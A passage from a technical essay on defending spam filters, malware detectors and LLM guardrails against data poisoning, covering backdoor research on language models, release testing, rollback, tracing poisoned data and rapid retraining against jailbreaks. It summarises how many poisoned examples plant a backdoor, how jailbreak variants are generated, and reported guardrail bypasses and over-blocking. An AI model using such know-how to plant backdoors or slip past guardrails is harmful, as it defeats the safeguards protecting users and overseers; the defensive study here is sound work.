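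They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the operator of a guardrail does. The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed, but the added examples were all harmless requests. Among the harmful requests, the team always used equal numbers of clean examples with refusals and poisoned examples with answers. The result therefore shows that unrelated clean data does little to dilute a backdoor, but not how well a large number of harmful requests with refusals would dilute it.

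Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, though the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden actions in a model that uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that required several phrases to appear together. With ten phrases, the model failed in most runs to learn the rule accurately, even from 10,000 examples.

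Evidence on whether adding clean data helps is mixed. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 600 poisoned examples meant to teach a model a certain persona had little effect alongside up to 1,000 clean examples. With 20,000 clean examples, two models showed the persona 72% and 77% of the time. Those runs also took more training steps, which may explain part of the increase. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that clean data could weaken a different attack if the defender had enough trusted data.

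*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the 250-document result, because the pretraining attack produced only gibberish and the models were much smaller than the most advanced ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

### What this means for small classifiers

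None of this shows that 250 messages can plant a backdoor in any spam filter. Severi and colleagues used thousands of marked files against their malware detectors. Their training set had a fixed size, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of marked files from the effect of their share of the set. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) has the same limitation. Its backdoor worked almost every time on film reviews with 1–2% poison, but on a hate speech data set, its success rate rose from 0% to only 60% as the poison increased from 0.5% to 10%.

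Theory suggests that the type of classifier affects how strong a backdoor trigger must be. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate the strength needed when the attacker supplies only a small share of the training data. If that share falls to a hundredth of its previous size, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of fixed measurements. For a model that learns its own features, it must be only about three times as strong. The exact result is for a single artificial neuron, but small image networks showed the same difference.

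A limit on share should therefore protect a linear filter better than a neural one, especially against malware authors, who have less freedom than spammers to make a mark stronger.

Limiting the share of training data that an attacker can corrupt also remains useful against attacks meant to make a classifier worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* and found that performance on clean text worsened roughly as a power of the corrupted share. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is also of this kind, because SpamBayes scores words based on how common they are in each class.

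A percentage limit protects less against backdoors as the pool grows, because it allows more poisoned messages. A 1% limit allows 700 in the mail filter's pool of 70,000 and 70,000 in a pool of 7 million. The operator should also limit the count, such as by accepting at most 50 examples that share the same rare string. This would also exclude some examples from real campaigns, but a filter that catches a campaign after 50 examples gains little from the next 500.

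Under the lethal dose conjecture, the number of poisoned examples that the best method can tolerate grows with the training set. The findings of Souly and colleagues are consistent with this, because they trained models in the ordinary way, which gained no such protection from more data. Partition aggregation does tolerate more poison as the training set grows, if the operator keeps the parts the same size. With 280 items in each part, a pool of 700,000 would have 2,500 parts, and a unanimous verdict would tolerate 1,250 poisoned examples instead of 125. A new attack would then also need about ten times as many examples to win the vote.

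## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a new version

Even a cautious training method can produce a bad version, so the operator should test each one before using it to block anyone's mail. A careful release has four steps:

1. Run the new version on a trusted test set of known attacks and normal traffic.
2. Run it silently beside the old version on the same live traffic. The old version still makes all the decisions, and the operator compares the two sets of verdicts.
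3. Let the new version make the decisions for a small fraction of the traffic, such as 1%.
4. Extend it to all the traffic.

Bursztein recommends most of these precautions in his account of attempts to mislead Gmail's filter. He advises operators to build a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content, and to release only versions that classify it accurately. He also suggests comparing each new version with the previous one through a silent run (a "dark launch"), a trial on part of the traffic, or a replay of stored traffic. He gives no figures on how often such checks have stopped a bad version at Google.

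The three comparisons that Bursztein lists as alternatives reveal different faults. A silent run covers all the traffic and can't harm anyone, but it can't show how users would react to the new verdicts. A partial release can show their reactions, at some risk to the users involved. A replay is quick and can include traffic that a one-day run would miss, such as companies' end-of-month invoices.

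### Building the trusted test set

The mail filter's operator could keep outsiders from influencing the test set by filling it with its staff's outgoing mail, attacks that two analysts have confirmed, and attacks that its staff wrote. It should also keep near-copies of the test items out of the training pool. If the pool contains a copy of a newsletter in the test set, a correct verdict on that newsletter is weak evidence of how the filter will handle mail it has never seen.

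Overall error rates can hide damage. Suppose that the old version catches 980 of 1,000 known attacks, and the new version also catches 980 but misses 20 that the old one caught. The false negative rate hasn't changed, yet attackers can now reuse 20 attacks that used to fail. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this security regression and measures it with the negative flip rate:

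NFR = (items that the old version classified correctly and the new one misclassifies) / N

where N is the number of items in the test. In this example it is 2%.

Antivirus products can keep some old detections by using signatures, which match malware the company has already seen. But a slightly modified copy can escape a signature, so the operator still needs the classifier to recognise variants of those 20 attacks.

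### How large a test has to be

Suppose a new version misclassifies none of 3,000 legitimate items. If its true false positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, zero errors on n items gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 items with no errors.

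A rule of zero errors on 3,000 items would not suit the mail filter, whose normal false positive rate is already 0.1%. A version exactly as good as the current one would make three errors on average and fail the test 95% of the time. The operator needs to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, which takes more data. If each version classifies its own random sample of n legitimate items, a standard approximation is

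n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the old false positive rate and q is the higher rate that the operator wants to detect. The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, each version needs about 18,500 items. One version in five with a doubled rate would still pass. Cutting that to one in 20 takes about 32,400 items per version.

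Tests for missed attacks can be smaller than tests for false alarms because the filter's false negative rate is higher than its false positive rate. Detecting a rise in the false negative rate from 2% to 4% takes about 900 known attacks per version.

These figures assume independent samples. Running both versions on the same items usually requires fewer samples, because the operator can ignore items on which the versions agree. Near-copies raise the number required, because five thousand copies of one newsletter provide little more evidence than one copy. The operator should therefore count each group of near-copies as one item.

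### Reading a silent run

The mail filter receives about 41,600 legitimate messages an hour, so a silent run covers 18,500 in less than half an hour, or somewhat longer after allowing for near-copies. To compare the versions, an analyst needs to label only the messages on which they disagree.

In an invented example, the operator runs a new version silently for a day, soon after the start of a campaign that the old version misses. The two versions disagree on 1,104 of the million messages:

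| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new version flags | 200 | 700 |
| Only the old version flags | 4 | 200 |

An analyst could estimate these numbers in less than two hours by checking 100 random messages from each row, at 30 seconds each. The new version catches 196 more malicious messages but wrongly flags 500 more legitimate ones, which brings its false positive rate to about 0.15%. At the earlier estimates of an hour per missed attack and six minutes per false alarm, it saves 196 hours a day and adds 50 hours of work on false alarms. The operator should probably release it and then try to reduce the false alarms, although a rule against any increase in false positives would prevent the release.

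A silent run can't reveal attacks that both versions miss, because the versions agree on them. It is much better at revealing large failures. A version as bad as the poisoned SpamBayes filter would produce about 15,000 disagreements in the first hour.

The operator can reasonably run each ordinary weekly release silently for a whole day before it goes live. Given the earlier figures for slow decay and sudden campaigns, an extra day of delay lets through only about 21 more malicious messages a week.

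The partial release can then catch faults that appear only once the new verdicts take effect, such as an error in the software that moves messages to the spam folder. If such an error misplaced 36% of legitimate mail, a day at 1% of traffic would waste about 360 hours instead of 36,000. The operator shouldn't judge this stage by complaints alone, because few users check their spam folders and attackers can also submit complaints.

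### What the tests miss

A test set can reveal a backdoor only if some of its malicious items carry the attacker's mark. The backdoors that Severi and colleagues planted in malware detectors barely changed accuracy on unmarked files, so adding more unmarked test items would not have revealed them. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) argue that defences struggle with poisoning mainly because defenders look for the weakness before the attacker has used it.

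The operator can search for simple marks by taking strings that have recently become common in legitimate training examples and adding them to known attacks. If the new version catches attacks without a certain string but passes them with it, that string may be a mark. This works only if the operator tries the right string, and a mark may combine several strings.

Random test sets also miss harm to small groups. If one company sends one in 10,000 legitimate messages, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of its mail. A poisoned version could block all of the company's mail and still pass the test. The operator can reduce this risk by including, for example, 50 messages from each of several hundred important senders.

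Test sets also go out of date. A set collected in January contains none of the attacks that began in June, so a version that misses all of them could still pass. The operator therefore has to add recent items, but most of these come from live traffic, and a poisoner who gets mislabelled messages into the test set could make the operator reject good versions or accept bad ones. Waiting a few weeks and having two analysts check each label reduces that risk. The operator should also score old and new items separately, because good results on a large archive can hide poor results on recent attacks.

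Finally, a test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a version with a doubled false positive rate has a 20% chance of passing. If the developers produce five such versions and test each on a fresh sample, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same test set creates a further problem, because the developers learn which changes improve the score on those particular items. They can slow this by using one test set for everyday development and another only for release decisions. The second set also becomes less reliable eventually, so the operator should count its uses and replace it from time to time.

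### Slow decline across releases

Many operators would accept a new version that is slightly worse than the last in one respect if it is better in another. But if the operator compares each version only with the previous one, a tolerance of 5 percentage points per release allows a decline of up to 30 points over six releases.

A series of drugs can each seem about as good as the last while the treatment gradually gets worse, which drug researchers call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied the same problem in simulations of diagnostic software. A regulator compared each update with a reference version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients identified) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). It approved the update if tests showed that at least one measure was higher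 and neither was more than 5 points lower.

In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse measure switching at each update. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Reference for each update | Gradually worsening updates, starting at 0.788 | Alternating updates, starting at 0.697 |
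|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each proposed update only with the last version allowed a large decline when the updates kept getting worse. Comparing them only with the first version prevented this, but did badly when the first version was weak. Once the software had improved by 10 points, an update could lose most of that improvement and still look better than the first version. Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both cases.

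The policy in the last row also limited the expected number of bad updates approved over repeated tests, for example to 0.2 in any 15 periods. It divided that limit among the tests. With equal shares, each test could have only about a 1.3% chance of approving a bad update. Tests this strict need more data or approve good updates more slowly.

An operator of a security classifier should likewise compare each new version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, an attacker who poisons the data gradually can keep each change within the tolerance. The reference could combine an earlier version that the operator has examined closely with absolute limits, such as a false positive rate of no more than 0.15%.

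A fixed reference becomes less useful as attacks change. Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same, and their strictest policy failed when the ranking of versions changed over time. In that simulation, each proposed update was worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain moments. The policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that these guarantees hold only if the data keep the same distribution throughout. A security classifier does not meet this condition because attackers deliberately change the distribution of its data.

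The operator should renew the reference version periodically, perhaps every quarter, because a year-old version misses so many new attacks that a new version can easily match it. But if the operator promoted the current version each quarter without further checks, the same 5-point tolerance would allow a decline of 20 points a year. Another policy that Feng and colleagues tested avoids this by accepting a new reference only if it is better than the old one. For a mail filter, that could mean better results on recent traffic, with no significant loss on archived attacks that criminals might reuse.

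### Updates that went everywhere at once

The July 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike shows the damage that fast updates can do when they are not released in stages, although it involved neither poisoning nor retraining.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the company's software. New versions, including the machine-learning models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent out rules for detecting new kinds of suspicious behaviour through a faster channel. An automatic validator checked these rules, but they were not released in stages.

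On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the update crashed millions of Windows devices in those 78 minutes. Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it but did not quickly restore those that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), just over 97% of Windows installations were back online after five days and about 99% after ten.

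CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the software. The new type of rule had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. In the company's tests, and in the four earlier rules of this type that it had released without trouble, the 21st field could match anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The rule released on 19 July was the first to require a particular value in that field. When the program tried to check that field, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

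The engineers had trusted the new rule partly because earlier rules had worked, but the new rule used a field that none of the earlier ones had, so their success was no evidence about that field. A classifier with a backdoor can likewise build up a good record until someone sends it an input containing the mark that triggers the backdoor.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing rules on the fast channel in stages. Each rule goes first to a small group of machines and then to increasingly large groups, with a pause after each stage to collect data. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive the rules.

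A failure at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other companies, more closely resembled the release of a classifier (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query refreshes the file that lists the model's features, and the file goes to the whole network so that the company can respond quickly to new bots.

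On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query to list many features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the limit of 200 in the software that handled customers' traffic, and that software failed. An older version of that software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

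An automatic test detected the problem within minutes, but the main disruption lasted about three hours. At first only part of the database had changed, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. This made the engineers wrongly suspect an attack. They resolved the disruption by stopping the system from producing new files and restoring an old one that they knew worked. An operator with automatic updates needs to be able to do both, because if Cloudflare had restored the old file without stopping the updates, another bad file could have replaced it within five minutes.

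Even a short initial release to a small part of the network would probably have revealed both faults. Holding an urgent mail filter update at 1% of traffic for 15 minutes would let through about two more messages from a campaign that sends 200 a day.

### Withdrawing a version

To withdraw a version quickly, the operator needs a complete copy of an earlier one. That includes the model, its thresholds and the code that turns each message into features, because an old model may not work with new feature code. The operator should also keep a record of every training example, with its source, its arrival time, who or what labelled it, and why the operator selected it. Without that record, the operator can remove the bad version but can't easily find out what went wrong.

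Whether to withdraw a new version depends on what the old one would miss. If the mail filter has learned to catch a new campaign in the past two weeks, restoring the version from before then might let through another 196 malicious messages a day. That is still worthwhile if the new version wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, which wastes about 900 extra hours a day. It may not be worthwhile if analysts have found a backdoor and know its mark, because the operator could keep the current version for a few days and send any message with that mark to an analyst.

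The operator should set the thresholds for automatic withdrawal in advance and base them on measurements that outsiders can't easily influence. If a wave of complaints could trigger a withdrawal, an attacker could use one to remove a version that had just learned to block him.

### Tracing a bad decision to its data

After withdrawing a version, the operator has to find the examples that caused the error. Shan and colleagues developed a method for neural networks that starts with one misclassified input and gradually rules out innocent training data:

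1. Estimate how forgetting each training example would change the network's final layer.
2. Divide the examples into two groups according to those estimates.
3. Make the network forget one group, by training it to give no preference to any label for those examples while still fitting the rest.
4. Classify the original input again. If the network is at least as confident in its wrong answer, clear the group of suspicion.
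5. Divide the remaining examples and repeat until no further group can be cleared.

The method tests groups because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. In step 4 it compares the network's loss, a number that is low when the network is confident in a given label. If x is the misclassified input, y is the wrong label, F is the original network and F⁻ is the network after forgetting, the method clears the group when

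ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

In one image test, the average loss started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the network unlearned a clean group of training data and rose to 6.91 when the network unlearned the poisoned group.

Shan and colleagues tried the method on the malware backdoor developed by Severi and colleagues, using the same EMBER training set. Of the files it identified, 99.2% were poisoned, and it found 98.2% of all the poisoned files. Each search took about 58 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. At these rates, if an attacker planted 6,000 files, the method would find about 5,890, miss about 110 and wrongly flag about 50 clean ones. Two older defences that the team adapted for the same task found few or none of the poisoned files.

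The poisoned examples that the method misses may not matter much. In a face-recognition test, removing the missed images reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned images at random reduced it by 1.02%. Wrong accusations can matter more, because they may lead the operator to close an account or drop a supplier. An analyst should look at the evidence before the operator does either.

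Attackers can try to hide by making poisoned examples look more like ordinary ones, or by adding harmless examples that fall between the two. In the team's image tests, these tricks weakened the attacks much more than the tracing, but the team did not try them on the malware detector. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that the method works less well when the training data are unbalanced, as an operator's data may well be.

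The method also needs the full training set and an example of the harm. It can't search for a backdoor that nobody has used yet. It assumes that poisoning caused the error, so the operator first has to consider whether the attacker instead found an input that an unpoisoned classifier would also get wrong.

Stored records may show that most of the suspect examples came from a few accounts or one supplier. If so, the operator can remove everything from those sources, along with any labels that the poisoned versions assigned, and train a new version from scratch. The operator should add the misclassified input to the trusted test set, together with other known attacks that carry the same mark. If the new version still lets them through, some poisoned data is probably still in the training pool.

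### When every stored version is poisoned

Going back to an earlier version fails if the poison entered the pool before the operator trained the oldest version it still has. An attacker with a backdoor can cause this by waiting to use it. Suppose the mail filter's operator trains a new version from scratch each week on the last ten weeks of data and keeps the latest eight versions. If an attacker plants his examples in the first week and doesn't use the mark until the tenth, the operator then has only the versions from weeks three to ten, all trained on the poisoned batch.

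With a ten-week training window, the operator should keep at least the current version and the ten before it. The oldest of these shares no weekly batch with the current one, so it can't have been trained on the same planted examples. It could still have been trained on earlier ones if the attacker has been sending them steadily, and it would miss any campaign that began in the last ten weeks. If the operator keeps all past data or continues training the old model, no fixed number of stored versions is enough, because the effect of an old batch may never disappear completely.

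Dated training data are more useful than a collection of old models, because the operator can remove the suspect examples from every batch and build a new version trained on the recent attacks but not the poisoned examples. If the operator has deleted the old data, or can't tell which sources the attacker used, it may have to start again from a small set of examples that outsiders could not have influenced and accept a weaker filter while it collects more.

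## Answering a new attack within hours

One sudden campaign can do most of its harm before the next scheduled release, even if attacks change slowly on average, as they did in the ten months of jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues studied. On the mail filter's weekly schedule, a campaign runs for about six and a half days on average. At 196 extra misses a day, the filter lets through about 1,270 more malicious messages.

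Within hours, the operator can put in place a narrow measure that expires unless somebody renews it. It can then train a new version of the classifier to take over.

### Temporary measures

The table compares the main temporary measures with retraining. The times are rough estimates for a mail filter, not measurements.

| Measure | Time to take effect | What it stops | How to undo it | Harm if an attacker planted the alarm |
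|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a sender or account | Minutes | That source, until the attacker switches to another | Remove the block | An innocent sender's mail stops arriving |
| Block messages with a certain link or phrase | About an hour, including a test on stored mail | Copies of the campaign, until the attacker rewords them | Delete the rule | Legitimate mail with the same link or phrase stops arriving |
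| Hold such messages for an analyst | About an hour | The same copies | Release the held messages | Legitimate mail arrives late and analysts lose time |
| Lower the threshold for all mail | Minutes | Messages that scored just below the old threshold | Restore the old threshold | Every user gets more false positives |
| Retrain the classifier | A day or more | The campaign and many of its variants | Withdraw the version and remove the examples from the pool | The error can spread to other kinds of mail and to later versions |

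A rule that stops the whole campaign prevents 196 misses a day. At the earlier estimates of an hour per miss and six minutes per false alarm, the rule saves time overall as long as it wrongly flags fewer than 1,960 legitimate messages a day. If lowering the threshold instead raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the filter would wrongly flag about 2,000 more messages a day, which would waste more time than stopping the campaign could save. The campaign's messages might also still score below the new threshold.

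Once a retrained classifier catches the campaign, the rule is no longer needed but still blocks some legitimate mail. Suppose each rule wrongly flags 100 messages a day, and the operator adds a new rule every ten weeks and never removes any. After two years, the rules would wrongly flag about 1,000 messages a day, as many as the classifier itself. Giving each rule an expiry date prevents this without anyone having to remember to delete old rules.

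Expiry also limits the damage when an attacker tricks the operator into blocking legitimate mail. An attacker might send phishing messages that link to a rival's website, hoping the operator will block every message with that link. If the blocking rule expires after three days, the rival loses three days' mail, whereas phishing messages used for training stay in the training pool for ten weeks.

Before renewing a rule, an analyst should read a random sample of its matches, which takes about ten minutes for 20 messages, and renew it only if most are malicious. A high number of matches isn't enough reason to renew, because a rule that blocks a popular newsletter would also catch many messages. With a three-day limit, the operator would have to do this check at most three times before a retrained version arrived.

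A rule can also interfere with retraining. If it blocks the campaign's messages before they reach the training pool, the classifier never learns to recognise them. The operator should copy the blocked messages to the pool and have an analyst label them, because labels taken from the rule would carry its mistakes into the next version. The operator should also test that version with the rule switched off, to see whether the classifier can catch the campaign alone.

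An attacker may stop and wait for the rule to expire. The operator can detect the campaign's return by keeping the expired rule running to record matches without blocking them.

### Rapid Response

Guardrail operators have so few examples of a new jailbreak that even retraining immediately may achieve little. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, proposed first generating more examples similar to those few. They argued that no known guardrail withstands every jailbreak, so developers should aim to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples.

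They call the multiplication jailbreak proliferation. A language model receives one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. It summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new jailbreak that applies the same strategy to the new request. The team made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy and compared five ways of using the results:

- Fine-tuning trains the guardrail on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
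- The regex method has a language model write a text pattern for each jailbreak and variant. The system blocks any prompt that matches one of the patterns.
- The embedding method turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple linear classifier on the lists.
- The few-shot method shows the guardrail the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it classifies a prompt.
- The defence-prompt method adds a short reminder to the user's prompt, written to stop the model from complying with a jailbreak.

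The tests covered six jailbreak strategies and three language models. For each strategy, the team also tried a variant that the defence had not seen. For example, one strategy hides the harmful request in a code. The defence had seen examples that used a Caesar cipher or replaced letters with numbers, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

Fine-tuning worked best. With a single observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% and that of the unseen variants by 93.6%. Variety among the training examples mattered more than their number. When the team trained on enough copies of the observed jailbreaks to match the size of the full set of variants, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the variants.

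The regex method also cut the success of the observed strategies more than fifteenfold after one example, but it did much worse than fine-tuning against variants it hadn't seen. This supports using a rule first and a retrained classifier later. An operator can add or delete a text pattern without changing the classifier, but attackers can get around a pattern more easily than a retrained classifier.

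All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for fine-tuning. The test probably understated that increase, because the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot messages, and the team reset the guardrail's threshold after training to keep refusals at their earlier level on the training data. The collection's creators had also filtered out inappropriate content, which probably removed some of the borderline requests that a stricter guardrail is most likely to refuse by mistake.

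Some refusals may come from bad variants. In one example the team published, the language model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for weapon instructions, but it asked how to build a device that warns a community about an emergency. A guardrail trained on this as a jailbreak would become more likely to block harmless questions, even though no attacker had interfered.

### Updates at Anthropic

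Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later test of the same method on the company's own classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier guardrail and split them by date. Training on variants of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is a fairer test than shuffling, but both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than future attacks will.

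The false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected adding harmless examples of advanced biology would probably correct this.

The new classifier took 30–40 minutes to build and one to two hours to evaluate, but deploying it could take days. The company's plan allows one to ten days for adjusting a classifier and weeks to months for flaws that need a new kind of defence. As with the mail filter, training is a small part of the delay, so faster training alone would not help much.

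An update in June 2026 shows how blocking a new attack can inconvenience users. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a language model with guardrails against use in cyberattacks, when Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass them and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company promised to reduce these errors later but set no date. Earlier that month, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

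Anthropic considered the reported bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But the US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the report, and Anthropic had suspended access for everyone. The company decided to accept more false positives under that pressure, so we can infer little about what it would have done otherwise.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it did not yet have a more precise classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff later rewrote the rules for what to block, with advice from outside experts, and used them to produce new training data. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier triggered about 85% less often on biology requests, so most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary under the new rules. The broad classifier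 had been in place for about eight weeks, since launch, although the model was unavailable for part of that time.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, a less capable model answers it instead. A mistaken block therefore does less harm, whether it comes from an ordinary error or from a false alarm planted by an attacker. A mail filter could similarly deliver a suspect message with its links disabled.

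The operator also has to decide which alarms deserve an emergency response. Anthropic has published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, however widely known it is. The company plans to start deploying preliminary measures against a jailbreak in the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

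Confirming a reported attack matters because some reports are doubtful. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model's safeguards shortly after launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. If an operator added a block after every such claim, outsiders could get harmless requests blocked just by making one.

### Sangfor's automated loop

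*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of fast retraining in production. It describes how Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, updates the guardrail it sells to other businesses. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the research as an intern there.

The guardrail is a small language model that labels conversations harmful or harmless. Each update has six steps:

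1. Security staff confirm that the guardrail is missing a new kind of attack. They collect at least 30 examples and write a description of what counts as harmful.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless.
3. Another automated system checks the labels against the staff's description and sends faulty examples back for correction.
4. The current guardrail classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every "hard" example, meaning one that the guardrail gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, and adds a smaller number of easy ones.
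5. The system trains a new guardrail, starting again from the original language model and using the examples kept from this round and all earlier ones.
6. The new guardrail goes into service if it passes the release tests.

Staff spend about two hours on the first step. Writing the examples takes about five hours, checking and selecting them takes three, and training takes six, for a total of about 16 hours. Some updates need a further training stage, which brings the total to 24. Staff previously spent 40–90 hours labelling examples and retraining the guardrail for each new threat.

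From April to June 2026, Sangfor needed to add 15 new threats, and the automated system handled 14 of them. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training text, so staff took over. Before this, the team could add only three or four threats a month.

The company reported these figures itself, and passing its release tests doesn't prove that attackers stopped getting through. But the team published its test sets and tested the final guardrail against three attacks taken from other researchers' work, which provides some outside check.

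The system still relies heavily on people to find new threats. Staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums. They hear about new kinds of harmful content mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. The system also looks for live conversations unlike the training data, and alerts staff when it finds a group of at least 30.

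Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains a guardrail when it detects unusual prompts. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because the messages looked like ordinary text.

### What the release tests allow

Sangfor's release rule uses F1, the score that combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

F1 = 100 · 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

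TP is the number of harmful inputs caught, FP the number of harmless inputs wrongly flagged, and FN the number of harmful inputs missed. The gambling test set has 357 harmful requests and 399 harmless ones. The updated guardrail caught 353 of the harmful requests, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones, so its F1 was about 98.6.

The system releases a new version of the guardrail if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If the version fails this test and scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new examples and tries again. If it fails with a score of 90 or more, the system gives it an extra training stage that penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. After a second failure, staff take over.

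A version can pass with an F1 of 95 despite many false positives. If it caught every harmful request in the gambling test, it could wrongly flag 37 of the 399 harmless ones, or 9%, and still pass. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. If the updated guardrail had the same error rates on the mail filter's traffic, where one message in 1,000 is malicious, its F1 would be about 12. The guardrail's false positive rate would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic, because the test uses harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Even so, an operator who adopts this rule should add a separate limit on false positives in ordinary traffic.

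F1 can also make detection look better than it is. The tests based on other researchers' attacks contain no harmless inputs, so a guardrail can't produce false positives on them. The final version's F1 scores of 94, 97 and 92 mean that it caught about 89%, 94% and 86% of the attacks.

The 5-point tolerance is measured against the previous version, so small losses could add up over several releases. This did not happen with jailbreaks written in classical Chinese, the first threat in the study. The guardrail scored 96.7 on them after the first update and 96.2 five updates later.

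The gambling update also shows why the system keeps some easy examples. The old guardrail missed more than half of the harmful gambling requests, so most of its mistakes were on the harmful side. The team trained new versions on different selections from the same 4,000 examples:

| Examples used | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.01% | 97.3 |
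| Hard only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.77% | 90.1 |
| Hard, plus easy ones with the larger share taken from the harmful side | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.02% | 94.0 |
| Hard, plus easy ones with the larger share taken from the harmless side | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.50% | 98.6 |

Training only on hard cases gave the guardrail too few harmless requests to learn from. It wrongly flagged 35 of the 399 harmless requests in the test, compared with 6 under Sangfor's method. Sangfor's method also caught 7 more harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2 fewer harmless ones than training on all the examples. In a second comparison, on role-play jailbreaks, these two methods had almost identical F1 scores. Sangfor's careful selection of examples saved training data in both cases but did not reliably make the guardrail more accurate.

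### If some of the thirty examples are planted

Ming and colleagues keep people at the start of each update and claim that this makes the loop "hard to poison", but they did not test the claim by planting examples.

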